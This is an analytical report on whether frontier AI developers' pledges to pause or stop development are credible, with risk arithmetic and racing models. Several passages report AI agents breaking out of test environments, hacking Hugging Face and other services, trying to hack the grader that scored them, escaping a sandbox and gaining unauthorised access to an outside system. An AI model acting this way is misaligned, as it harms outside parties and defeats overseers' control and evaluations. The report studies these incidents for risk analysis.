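# Staying in the AI race with a plan to stop in time

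## Who builds AI while warning that it is dangerous, and what do they say about stopping?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Senior people at all three say publicly that the technology could do enormous harm, and all three keep making it more capable. They justify this partly by saying, some more firmly than others, that they will pause, slow down or change course before the danger is real. In this report, an exit is any deliberate step of this kind out of the race.

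### What the developers have promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the plainest promise to stop. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. After the third reason he added, in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

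Amodei makes this promise in a parenthesis, and it depends on only one of the three grounds. Suppose Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but a Chinese company carried on regardless. The fear of authoritarian states would then be a reason to break the promise, and Amodei does not say whether Anthropic would still keep it. A week later he opposed a pause by the US industry alone. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wanted a pause only as part of a global move that included China, and thought the chances of China joining were "very low", though worth a try. The freeze would also have to be verifiable, as Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). The two statements do not strictly conflict, since one concerns what Anthropic would do if it changed its mind and the other concerns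 national policy, but they leave open whether Anthropic would stop if a Chinese company did not.

OpenAI published its version, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also asked for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future, and they want every frontier lab to commit to the same. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

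OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more direct in September. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", where scaling means training with ever more computing power. He leaves OpenAI to judge when this is needed. He added that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer".

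Google DeepMind's leaders have promised less. In July 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, described the field as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes an American standards body that would test frontier models and could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the labs. He does not say there that Google DeepMind would stop by itself. Hassabis has since become the lab's chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has succeeded him as chief executive (The Information, *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*).

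When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down, Hassabis replied that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, called the proposal worth considering and said that the industry must not let capabilities run ahead of safety measures, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Yet by October Hassabis was arguing that it would be a mistake to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, and that bad rules do more harm than no rules, in an interview that 程 summarised in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). He can hold both views because a standards body that starts with voluntary testing is very different from a law, but a slowdown that depends on such a body can't begin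 until somebody sets one up.

### What they are afraid of

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that developers could lose control of their own systems, that attackers could use AI for hacking or biological terrorism, and that the technology could badly disrupt the economy. Hassabis adds nuclear threats, and Pachocki adds an extreme concentration of power among the few people who run the largest computers. Most of these dangers are familiar, though AI offers a new way to cause them. Loss of control is less familiar and does not require a malicious user. An AI would pursue an objective that its makers did not intend, and they would be unable to correct it or switch it off.

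In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to Amodei, a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this forecast.

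Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though this is his personal estimate and not the company's position. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Timing is so pressing because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Amodei says this is the main reason progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, there is less and less time between the first clear warning and the last chance to act on it.

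### Two positions that are easy to mistake for this one

Some researchers think the risk is small, or at least much smaller than they once thought. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough, and David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Somebody as confident as Garriga-Alonso has little use for a plan to stop. But even at Dalrymple's lower estimate, the question of when to stop still matters, since no other industry would be allowed to run a 5% risk of killing everyone.

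Others want frontier development to stop now. In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). On the same panel, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had left the company in September over what he saw as a race with OpenAI towards systems that may be impossible to control. He wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "neither company is acting responsibly".

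Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended Anthropic as "trying its best". So two people can give the same odds of disaster and still disagree about whether to stop, because they differ on whether a careful company does more good inside the race and whether it would leave when the time came.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, rather than halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is explicit that training continues. Altman spoke in July of "the need to pace it", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic had said in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which is less than a decision to do either.

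### How a developer makes a model

Knowing how a company builds a model helps explain what it could stop. A model is an enormous file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the predictions. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. Pachocki says AI is "grown more than designed" and describes his company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

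In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This teaches models to reason in written steps and to work as agents. Developers also use RL to teach good conduct, usually with another AI scoring the model against written principles. Pachocki says that this works well in the average case but can be brittle, because the model may meet situations that its training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents refrained from tricking people, as they had learned to in training, but still broke into computer systems.

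Then the company uses the model internally, often for research on the next one, and may later release it by selling access or publishing the weights. The gap between internal use and release can matter a good deal. In September, Axios noted, OpenAI disclosed that a model stronger than any it had released had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI made the proof public but kept the model internal. Checking only whether a model is safe to sell would be too late to prevent some dangers, because a thief can steal weights as soon as they exist, and the July break-out began in a test environment.

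Developers publish policies on severe risks, called safety frameworks. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. If testers find that a model has reached a threshold, the company must have the safeguards in place or delay. This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, and required its strictest security for all work involving them. Pachocki wants such commitments to become mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, which suggests he doesn't think voluntary policies are enough.

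### What counts as an exit

News reports use "pause" for steps of very different sizes. They are easier to compare by what each one stops and what it costs.

| Step | What stops | What goes on | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding safeguards while continuing | Nothing | Training, internal use and sales | Staff time, computing power, some inconvenience to users |
| Withholding a release | Public access to one model | Training and internal use | Sales of that model |
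| Delaying a training run | Work on the next model, for weeks or months | Sales and use of existing models | Part of the lead over competitors |
| Halting development | All work on more capable models | Sales of existing models | The lead, future revenue, probably staff and investors |
| Leaving the field | Everything | Competitors' work | The whole business, and any influence over how others build AI |

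Adding safeguards while continuing to develop more capable models is not an exit. It may do more good than anything else in the table, but we can't tell from it whether the company would ever stop.

Withholding a release is a limited way to exit the race. It protects the public from misuse of the model but does little to prevent theft or loss of control inside the company. A developer that uses the unreleased model to speed up its own research may even reach the next danger sooner.

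Both Anthropic and OpenAI have recently delayed training, which goes further than delaying a release. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports this delay correctly but also describes Anthropic as holding off a release, which is a different thing. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune reported that in mid-August OpenAI's largest planned RL runs were still on hold, while smaller training and evaluations continued. In September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman put it in a statement quoted by Constantin.

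Halting development, which is roughly what Hendrycks wants from the whole field, goes well beyond even a long delay, and leaving the field goes further still. Coxon left as an individual and gave up a job. For Anthropic, leaving would mean abandoning the strategy Amodei uses to justify the company's existence, a "Race to the Top" in which its good practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to copy them. A company outside the industry has few practices to copy. Delay is an easier promise to keep than leaving, but also easier to cut short, because a developer can restart a delayed run whenever it likes, while leaving would be very hard to undo.

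### Three tests for a promise to stop

*Is the exit condition specified?* An exit condition is a circumstance in which a developer says it will make an exit. A good one lets two informed outsiders agree, from the same evidence, on whether it has been met, and specifies which exit follows. Outsiders can't check the condition in Amodei's parenthesis, because it depends on what "we" believe and only Anthropic can report a change in its beliefs. Altman and Brockman propose limits but have not yet specified any.

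A developer might set a clear condition for stopping and still have strong reasons to break its promise when the condition is met, with revenue at stake and competitors close behind. The New York legislator Alex Bores, whom Axios quotes, sees "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Amodei replies that his own company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The credibility of a promise to stop depends on whether anything besides goodwill would hold the developer to it, and on who could see it being broken.

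A developer has acted on its plan to stop if it named a condition in advance, evidence showed that the condition was met, and it then left the race. A pause after an accident counts for less than one the company had committed to before anything went wrong, but it still shows that the company can stop a run and bear the cost.

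## What is the argument for continuing now and stopping later?

The developers make their case for staying in the race piecemeal, in essays, interviews and policy documents. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Others will build advanced AI whether or not this developer does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk.
3. Today's models carry little risk of catastrophe.
4. The developer will see the danger coming.
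5. It will then be able and willing to stop.
6. Stopping then does more good than stopping now.

The conclusion is that a careful developer should continue for now and stop later. Amodei comes closest to holding all six premises, though he would probably word some of them more cautiously.

### Why the argument needs every premise

The argument for continuing now and stopping later assumes that others will build advanced AI anyway, so a worried developer can't prevent the danger just by not building it. It also assumes that a careful developer's presence doesn't make matters worse and that today's models aren't already likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer must be able to see the danger coming, or it won't know when to stop, and it must be willing to stop when that time comes. Finally, stopping later must do more good than stopping now, or there would be no reason to run the extra risk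 of waiting.

The argument for continuing now and stopping later needs all six premises. The first two, that others will build AI anyway and that a careful company lowers the total risk, would by themselves justify never leaving the race, because they concern only marginal risk, the risk that a developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. By that reasoning a company could build something it expected to be catastrophic, as long as its competitors' version would have been slightly worse. Amodei's "we would stop" and Altman and Brockman's pledge about superintelligence are both incompatible with this.

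An argument with six premises can also fail even if each premise is probably true. If the premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. The premises are not independent, since a company careful enough to improve its competitors' habits is probably also more likely to keep a promise, and this could make the true figure higher. Still, someone who finds each premise plausible should be much less sure of the conclusion than of any one premise.

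### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks the risk from building AI depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, so a company that does this well can lower it. He describes three ways such a company can also reduce the risk from the rest of the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. Anthropic's published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

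Amodei's most detailed example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many came because of a particular good practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it. He also says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

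Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence on how others behave, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The premise is therefore a claim about the net effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, that its example lowers this by two percentage points, and that the faster race it causes raises it by three. Anthropic would then have improved practices throughout the industry but raised the total risk to 11%. Amodei says that the company's track record "validates the overall strategy", but he gives no estimate of either effect.

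Amodei's case for continuing is harder to defend because he also argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. If time is that valuable, speeding up the field does a lot of harm, and a leading developer has to improve everyone else's conduct a lot to make up for it. Amodei could answer that Anthropic did little harm by speeding up the field in its early years, because he thinks time was worth much less then, but that would not excuse doing so today.

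There is also some evidence that the strategy can work. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most powerful model, Mythos Preview, from general release after it broke out of a test environment and found a way onto the open internet. Anthropic gave access first to companies that defend against hackers. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, Bau (2026) writes that he had always found Amodei's rationale a little odd and even convenient. He contrasts the decision with 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, and had nothing at stake. This time the danger had appeared in the lab and Anthropic had a lot of revenue to lose, so Bau concludes that the strategy is working, "at least so far".

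Bau describes restraint by one company. For the Race to the Top to work, competitors also have to copy it, and Bau was writing within days of the announcement, too early to see whether they would. There are signs of copying elsewhere. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. But it is hard to tell whether competitors are following Anthropic's example. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rival labs may have similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators. Amodei could help settle this by naming the practices he has in mind, which he doesn't do in his account of recruitment, and giving the dates when each company adopted them.

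The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely, accepts that the recruitment effect exists but still thinks the strategy is a bad deal. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its competitors into both. He thinks this might be worth it if the top were safe enough, but he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", in which case competitors who copy Anthropic perfectly will still be unsafe and will reach the danger sooner. He also worries that candidates may praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

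Mowshowitz adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, saying only that it works less powerfully. If a company can promote good practices without leading, Anthropic would need to show that the extra influence from being first justifies the extra speed. Being a close second also has a drawback, because it puts pressure on the leader, but Amodei's argument gives him a reason to be near the front and not much reason to be ahead.

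Openness is the third part of Amodei's mechanism, and on this point Anthropic has persuaded a critic. Mowshowitz was sceptical about its periodic risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts when it did not have to.

Another difficulty is that the same actions now often serve both Anthropic's mission and its commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but observes that the company asking everybody to slow down is the one winning. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to go public and talking of a $30 trillion market. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic does not rely only on setting an example either. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's success partly by whether AI safety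 becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law".

A careful developer can probably improve how its competitors behave. It is much less certain that the developer lowers the total risk, because nobody in this dispute has measured how much it speeds its competitors up.

### Low risk today

Anthropic publishes risk reports that set out its evidence that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers models up to 15 July. According to a summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated none of the four kinds of threat in the report above "low". The rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low".

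The ratings were much the same when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk from automated AI research as low because the model was still much less capable than the company's own researchers. It attributed the higher rating for misalignment to its own greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

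OpenAI's Astra models may have "critical" cyber capability, so not every risk at every company is "low". Some people think the risk is already too high to continue. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said in August that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier lab to be doing capabilities research. Mowshowitz did not agree yet, but was "a lot less confident" than he had been two weeks earlier.

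On the whole, though, outside reviewers have accepted Anthropic's ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of the August report. In the first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

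Even if the risk is low today, the developer may not see the danger coming. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the low rating will stop being accurate as they improve, and somebody has to notice when that happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges among its limitations that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

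One of the two premises can hold while the other fails. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. If they had, Anthropic was right about the danger but missed a warning that is meant to come while the risk is still low.

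Some of the confidence in past ratings also came from hindsight. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it called the risk "very low but not negligible", but METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to train or use a new model doesn't yet have that kind of evidence. On automated research, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The conclusion may well have been true, but a developer that relies on inadequate support could reach a wrong conclusion next time.

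Anthropic has also been late to discover some of its own safety failures. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on 133 million conversations with its contractors, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic found the gap, it revised its earlier risk rating for the worse. In a separate incident in January, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company identified this only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Neither lapse led to a catastrophe and, to its credit, Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Even so, seven months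 is a long time to miss an incident if the plan depends on spotting danger early.

Low risk today is even weaker evidence about whether a company would stop. As long as every report concludes that the risk is low, the company can carry on without having to keep its promise. Milder steps give only a hint of what it would do. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the day Amodei announced this along with the delay to its next pretraining run. Investors evidently didn't expect this much caution to cost the company a lot, and a real halt would be a much harder test.

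### Pausing early or late

Amodei wants to slow down now, but he thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense, because it was unclear what anybody would do with the extra time. Unlike today's models, those of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. In his view, trying to fix their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

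Other supporters of a late pause add three arguments. More advanced models could do much of the safety research, so each month of a later pause would achieve more. A company can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts, so it should save that time for when a pause would help most. And if developers stopped and no danger appeared, the public might turn against pausing and make the next pause impossible.

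Amodei's comparison with bacteria works well for research that needs a capable model to study, but less well for everything else that has to be ready. In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10%. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* that it wasn't realistic to have sufficient protection by then, partly because information security alone could take years to build. If it had been up to him, the world would have paused AI development at once, though he was unsure whether a partial pause would help.

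Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz also quotes, lists what he would like done if AI progress slowed. He wants much better tools for looking inside models and a big effort to automate alignment research, both of which benefit from advanced models. But he also wants well-funded independent auditors with plenty of practice, ways of governing superintelligence, and better defences against biological attack. People could have made a good start on those in 2023, when the models were weak. A pause then would have been useful, though less so for alignment research than a pause now.

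The researcher Katja Grace objects to waiting. She argues that nobody can "pause on a dime" at the moment it becomes important, because stopping takes time and AI would keep getting more dangerous while people worked out how to do it. She also thinks a pause now would make a later one much more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they assume it is impossible, and she expects that seeing one happen would change their minds. A pause now would also leave behind the means to carry out another, and she thinks nobody should want to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it. To the claim that the models aren't dangerous yet, she replies that some of them seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that waiting for certainty means starting very late.

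Amodei's experience supports her point about the means of reacting. In June 2026 he wrote that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had so far concentrated on policies that would "preserve optionality" and prepare for a fast reaction later. He said these policies were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. Then the evidence of danger became "undeniable", and by September he wanted the industry to slow down. He found that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need the government's help. When Amodei, one of the most prominent supporters of reacting later, decided that the time had come, the means of reacting did not yet exist.

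The best reply to Grace is that people can work out how to verify a pause, draft the agreements and get the legal permissions while development continues. Employees of AI companies who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July asked for roughly this. On this view, the main obstacle is that too few people believe AI will soon be dangerous, and that is already changing. Preparation would meet part of Grace's objection. But a plan that nobody has used is likely to have faults that only use would reveal, and companies have little reason to hurry with preparations for a pause that has no date.

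A first pause also may not make a second one easier. Covid lockdowns taught governments a lot, but they also created organised opposition to further lockdowns. A pause that let Chinese companies catch up, or that looked pointless afterwards, could create similar opposition to another pause. Some opponents of a pause instead fear that a body set up to enforce it would never agree to end it, and they point to the regulation of nuclear power. The outcome would probably depend on whether people thought the first pause had been fair and had achieved something, which is a reason to give an early pause a clear purpose and an end date.

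Others reply that stopping can be quick. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, but this did not stop anyone from training new ones. OpenAI has interrupted its own training twice since July, so a single developer can evidently stop a run. The difficulty Grace describes is greatest for an industry or a group of countries, which must first agree. A company's sudden halt covers only its own models, and if others continue, it lasts only as long as the company is willing to fall behind.

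Much of the disagreement is about how fast a month of pause gains in value and how fast the chance of being able to pause in time declines. Suppose a month of pause becomes 5% more useful with each month of waiting, but each month also carries a 3% chance of losing the opportunity, because the danger has arrived or the companies have become too hard to stop. Allowing for that risk, a pause a year from now would be worth about 25% more than one today. If the monthly risk were 6%, it would be worth about 15% less. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that Amodei can be right that time is worth more now than in 2023 and still be wrong to keep waiting.

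Attitudes toward a slowdown have shifted over the past few months. In September, Sloan (2026) wrote in *Pacing consensus* that he was struck by how even people at the top of the industry were coming to agree that one was needed. He quotes Pachocki, who hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. Amodei does not call for a halt, but his September forecast about swarms of agents leaves little time, since it puts the danger between March and September 2027. If agreeing on an industry-wide halt and putting it into effect takes a year, the work had to begin between March and September 2026 for the halt to come in time.

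## How costly is it to stop slightly too late?

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be to cause a catastrophe, so a developer that plans to stop in time has to guess. Economists call this a stopping problem, in which each further step brings a gain, some unknown step is disastrous, and the decision-maker has to choose when to stop. A developer that stops too early misses some of the benefits of AI for as long as it waits. How bad it is to stop too late depends mainly on how steeply the risk is rising by then.

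For each generation of models, let *p* be the chance that it causes a catastrophe, given that no earlier generation has done so. Let *q* be the chance that the developer sees a warning clear enough to act on, and let *d* be the delay, in generations, between that warning and a halt. If the developer halts after generation *n*, the total risk it has run is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Better tests raise *q*, and good preparation shortens *d*.

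### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Last generation built | Risk from that generation | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Third | 2% | 2.6% |
| Fourth | 8% | 10.4% |
| Fifth | 25% | 32.8% |

Suppose the developer should stop after the third generation, and has a 50% chance of recognising the danger then. If it misses the danger, it has a 60% chance of recognising it in the fourth generation, and is certain to recognise it by the fifth. If it stops as soon as it recognises the danger, it has a 50% chance of stopping on time, a 30% chance of stopping one generation late and a 20% chance of stopping two generations late. The expected risk is about 11%, more than four times the 2.6% it would face if it were certain to stop on time.

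About 60% of that expected risk comes from stopping two generations late, although this happens only one time in five. A developer that usually stops on time may therefore still face a large risk if it occasionally stops much too late.

Delay can do as much harm as poor detection. If the developer always recognised the danger in the third generation but needed one more generation to stop, the risk would be 10.4%, almost the same as with the unreliable warnings. The developer might lose that time checking the result, arguing about it or waiting to see what competitors do. A late warning and a missed one can be hard to tell apart, as with the January intrusion that Anthropic took seven months to identify.

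If the risk rose more slowly, being late would matter much less. With risks of 3% and 4% in the fourth and fifth generations, and the same chances of being late, the expected risk would be 4.8%. Earlier warnings would help even more. If the risk rose as steeply as in the table but every warning came one generation sooner, the developer would stop after the second, third or fourth generation, and the expected risk would be 3.2%. But half the time it would stop before building the third generation, which was worth having.

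People disagree about how bad it would be to stop slightly too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, counting only the interests of people alive today. In many versions of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then pause briefly before full deployment. But that pause needs very good timing if the risk is rising as steeply at that point as it does late in the table. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), instead calls for conservative limits, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

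The table also assumes that all the danger comes from building a new generation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates this "step hazard" from "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given ability in use. A pause removes only the step hazard. If the models already running carried a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, the risk over a year-long pause would still be about 11%.

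A catastrophe may already be under way when everything looks fine. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies decisions in which a step may lead to disaster only after an unpredictable delay. For example, someone might have stolen a model's weights months before using them. A developer that has reached the fourth generation unharmed therefore can't conclude that the third was safe. In Liski and Salanié's model, it can make sense to stop and resume later. A pause gives delayed harm time to appear.

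A pause also has to make the next step safer, or it only postpones the danger. Gan considers a scenario, based on judgments by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developer first spends all its computing power on safety research and then resumes, the risk can fall to 8%, but this means giving up 13% of the value of its services to customers over five years. Halving the risk takes about three months of this research. At that rate, cutting the fourth generation's risk in the table from 8% to 2% would take about six months.

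Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, though, and Gan stresses that regulators must write their rules before they know. If safety research were half as productive as in the scenario, those six months would become a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

### Racing teams

Competition can make every generation of AI riskier, as well as making stopping harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's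 safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety, *s*. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win without lowering its safety,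 so it has less to lose by lowering it.

The table below applies their formulas to μ = 2 and *e* = 1, where the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
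| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can win only by being less careful about safety. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because otherwise the second team would gain by taking less care and overtaking it. At *e* = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster.

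Extra teams make the race safer in some cases, such as when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting, because the winner is then rarely a weak and desperate team. Less enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

Teams in this model choose their level of safety once and cannot stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance step by step and can stop for good while still earning money from what they have built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though they still take the technology at least as far as a single firm without competitors would. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to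 stop in time after it does.

Knowledge of rivals therefore has opposite effects in the two models. Knowing how capable a competitor is can tempt a firm to cut corners, while knowing whether the competitor has stopped makes it easier for the firm to stop too. But when trust is moderate, detecting a stop faster can at first make matters worse, because each firm then prefers to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is low enough, one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model always ends in disaster.

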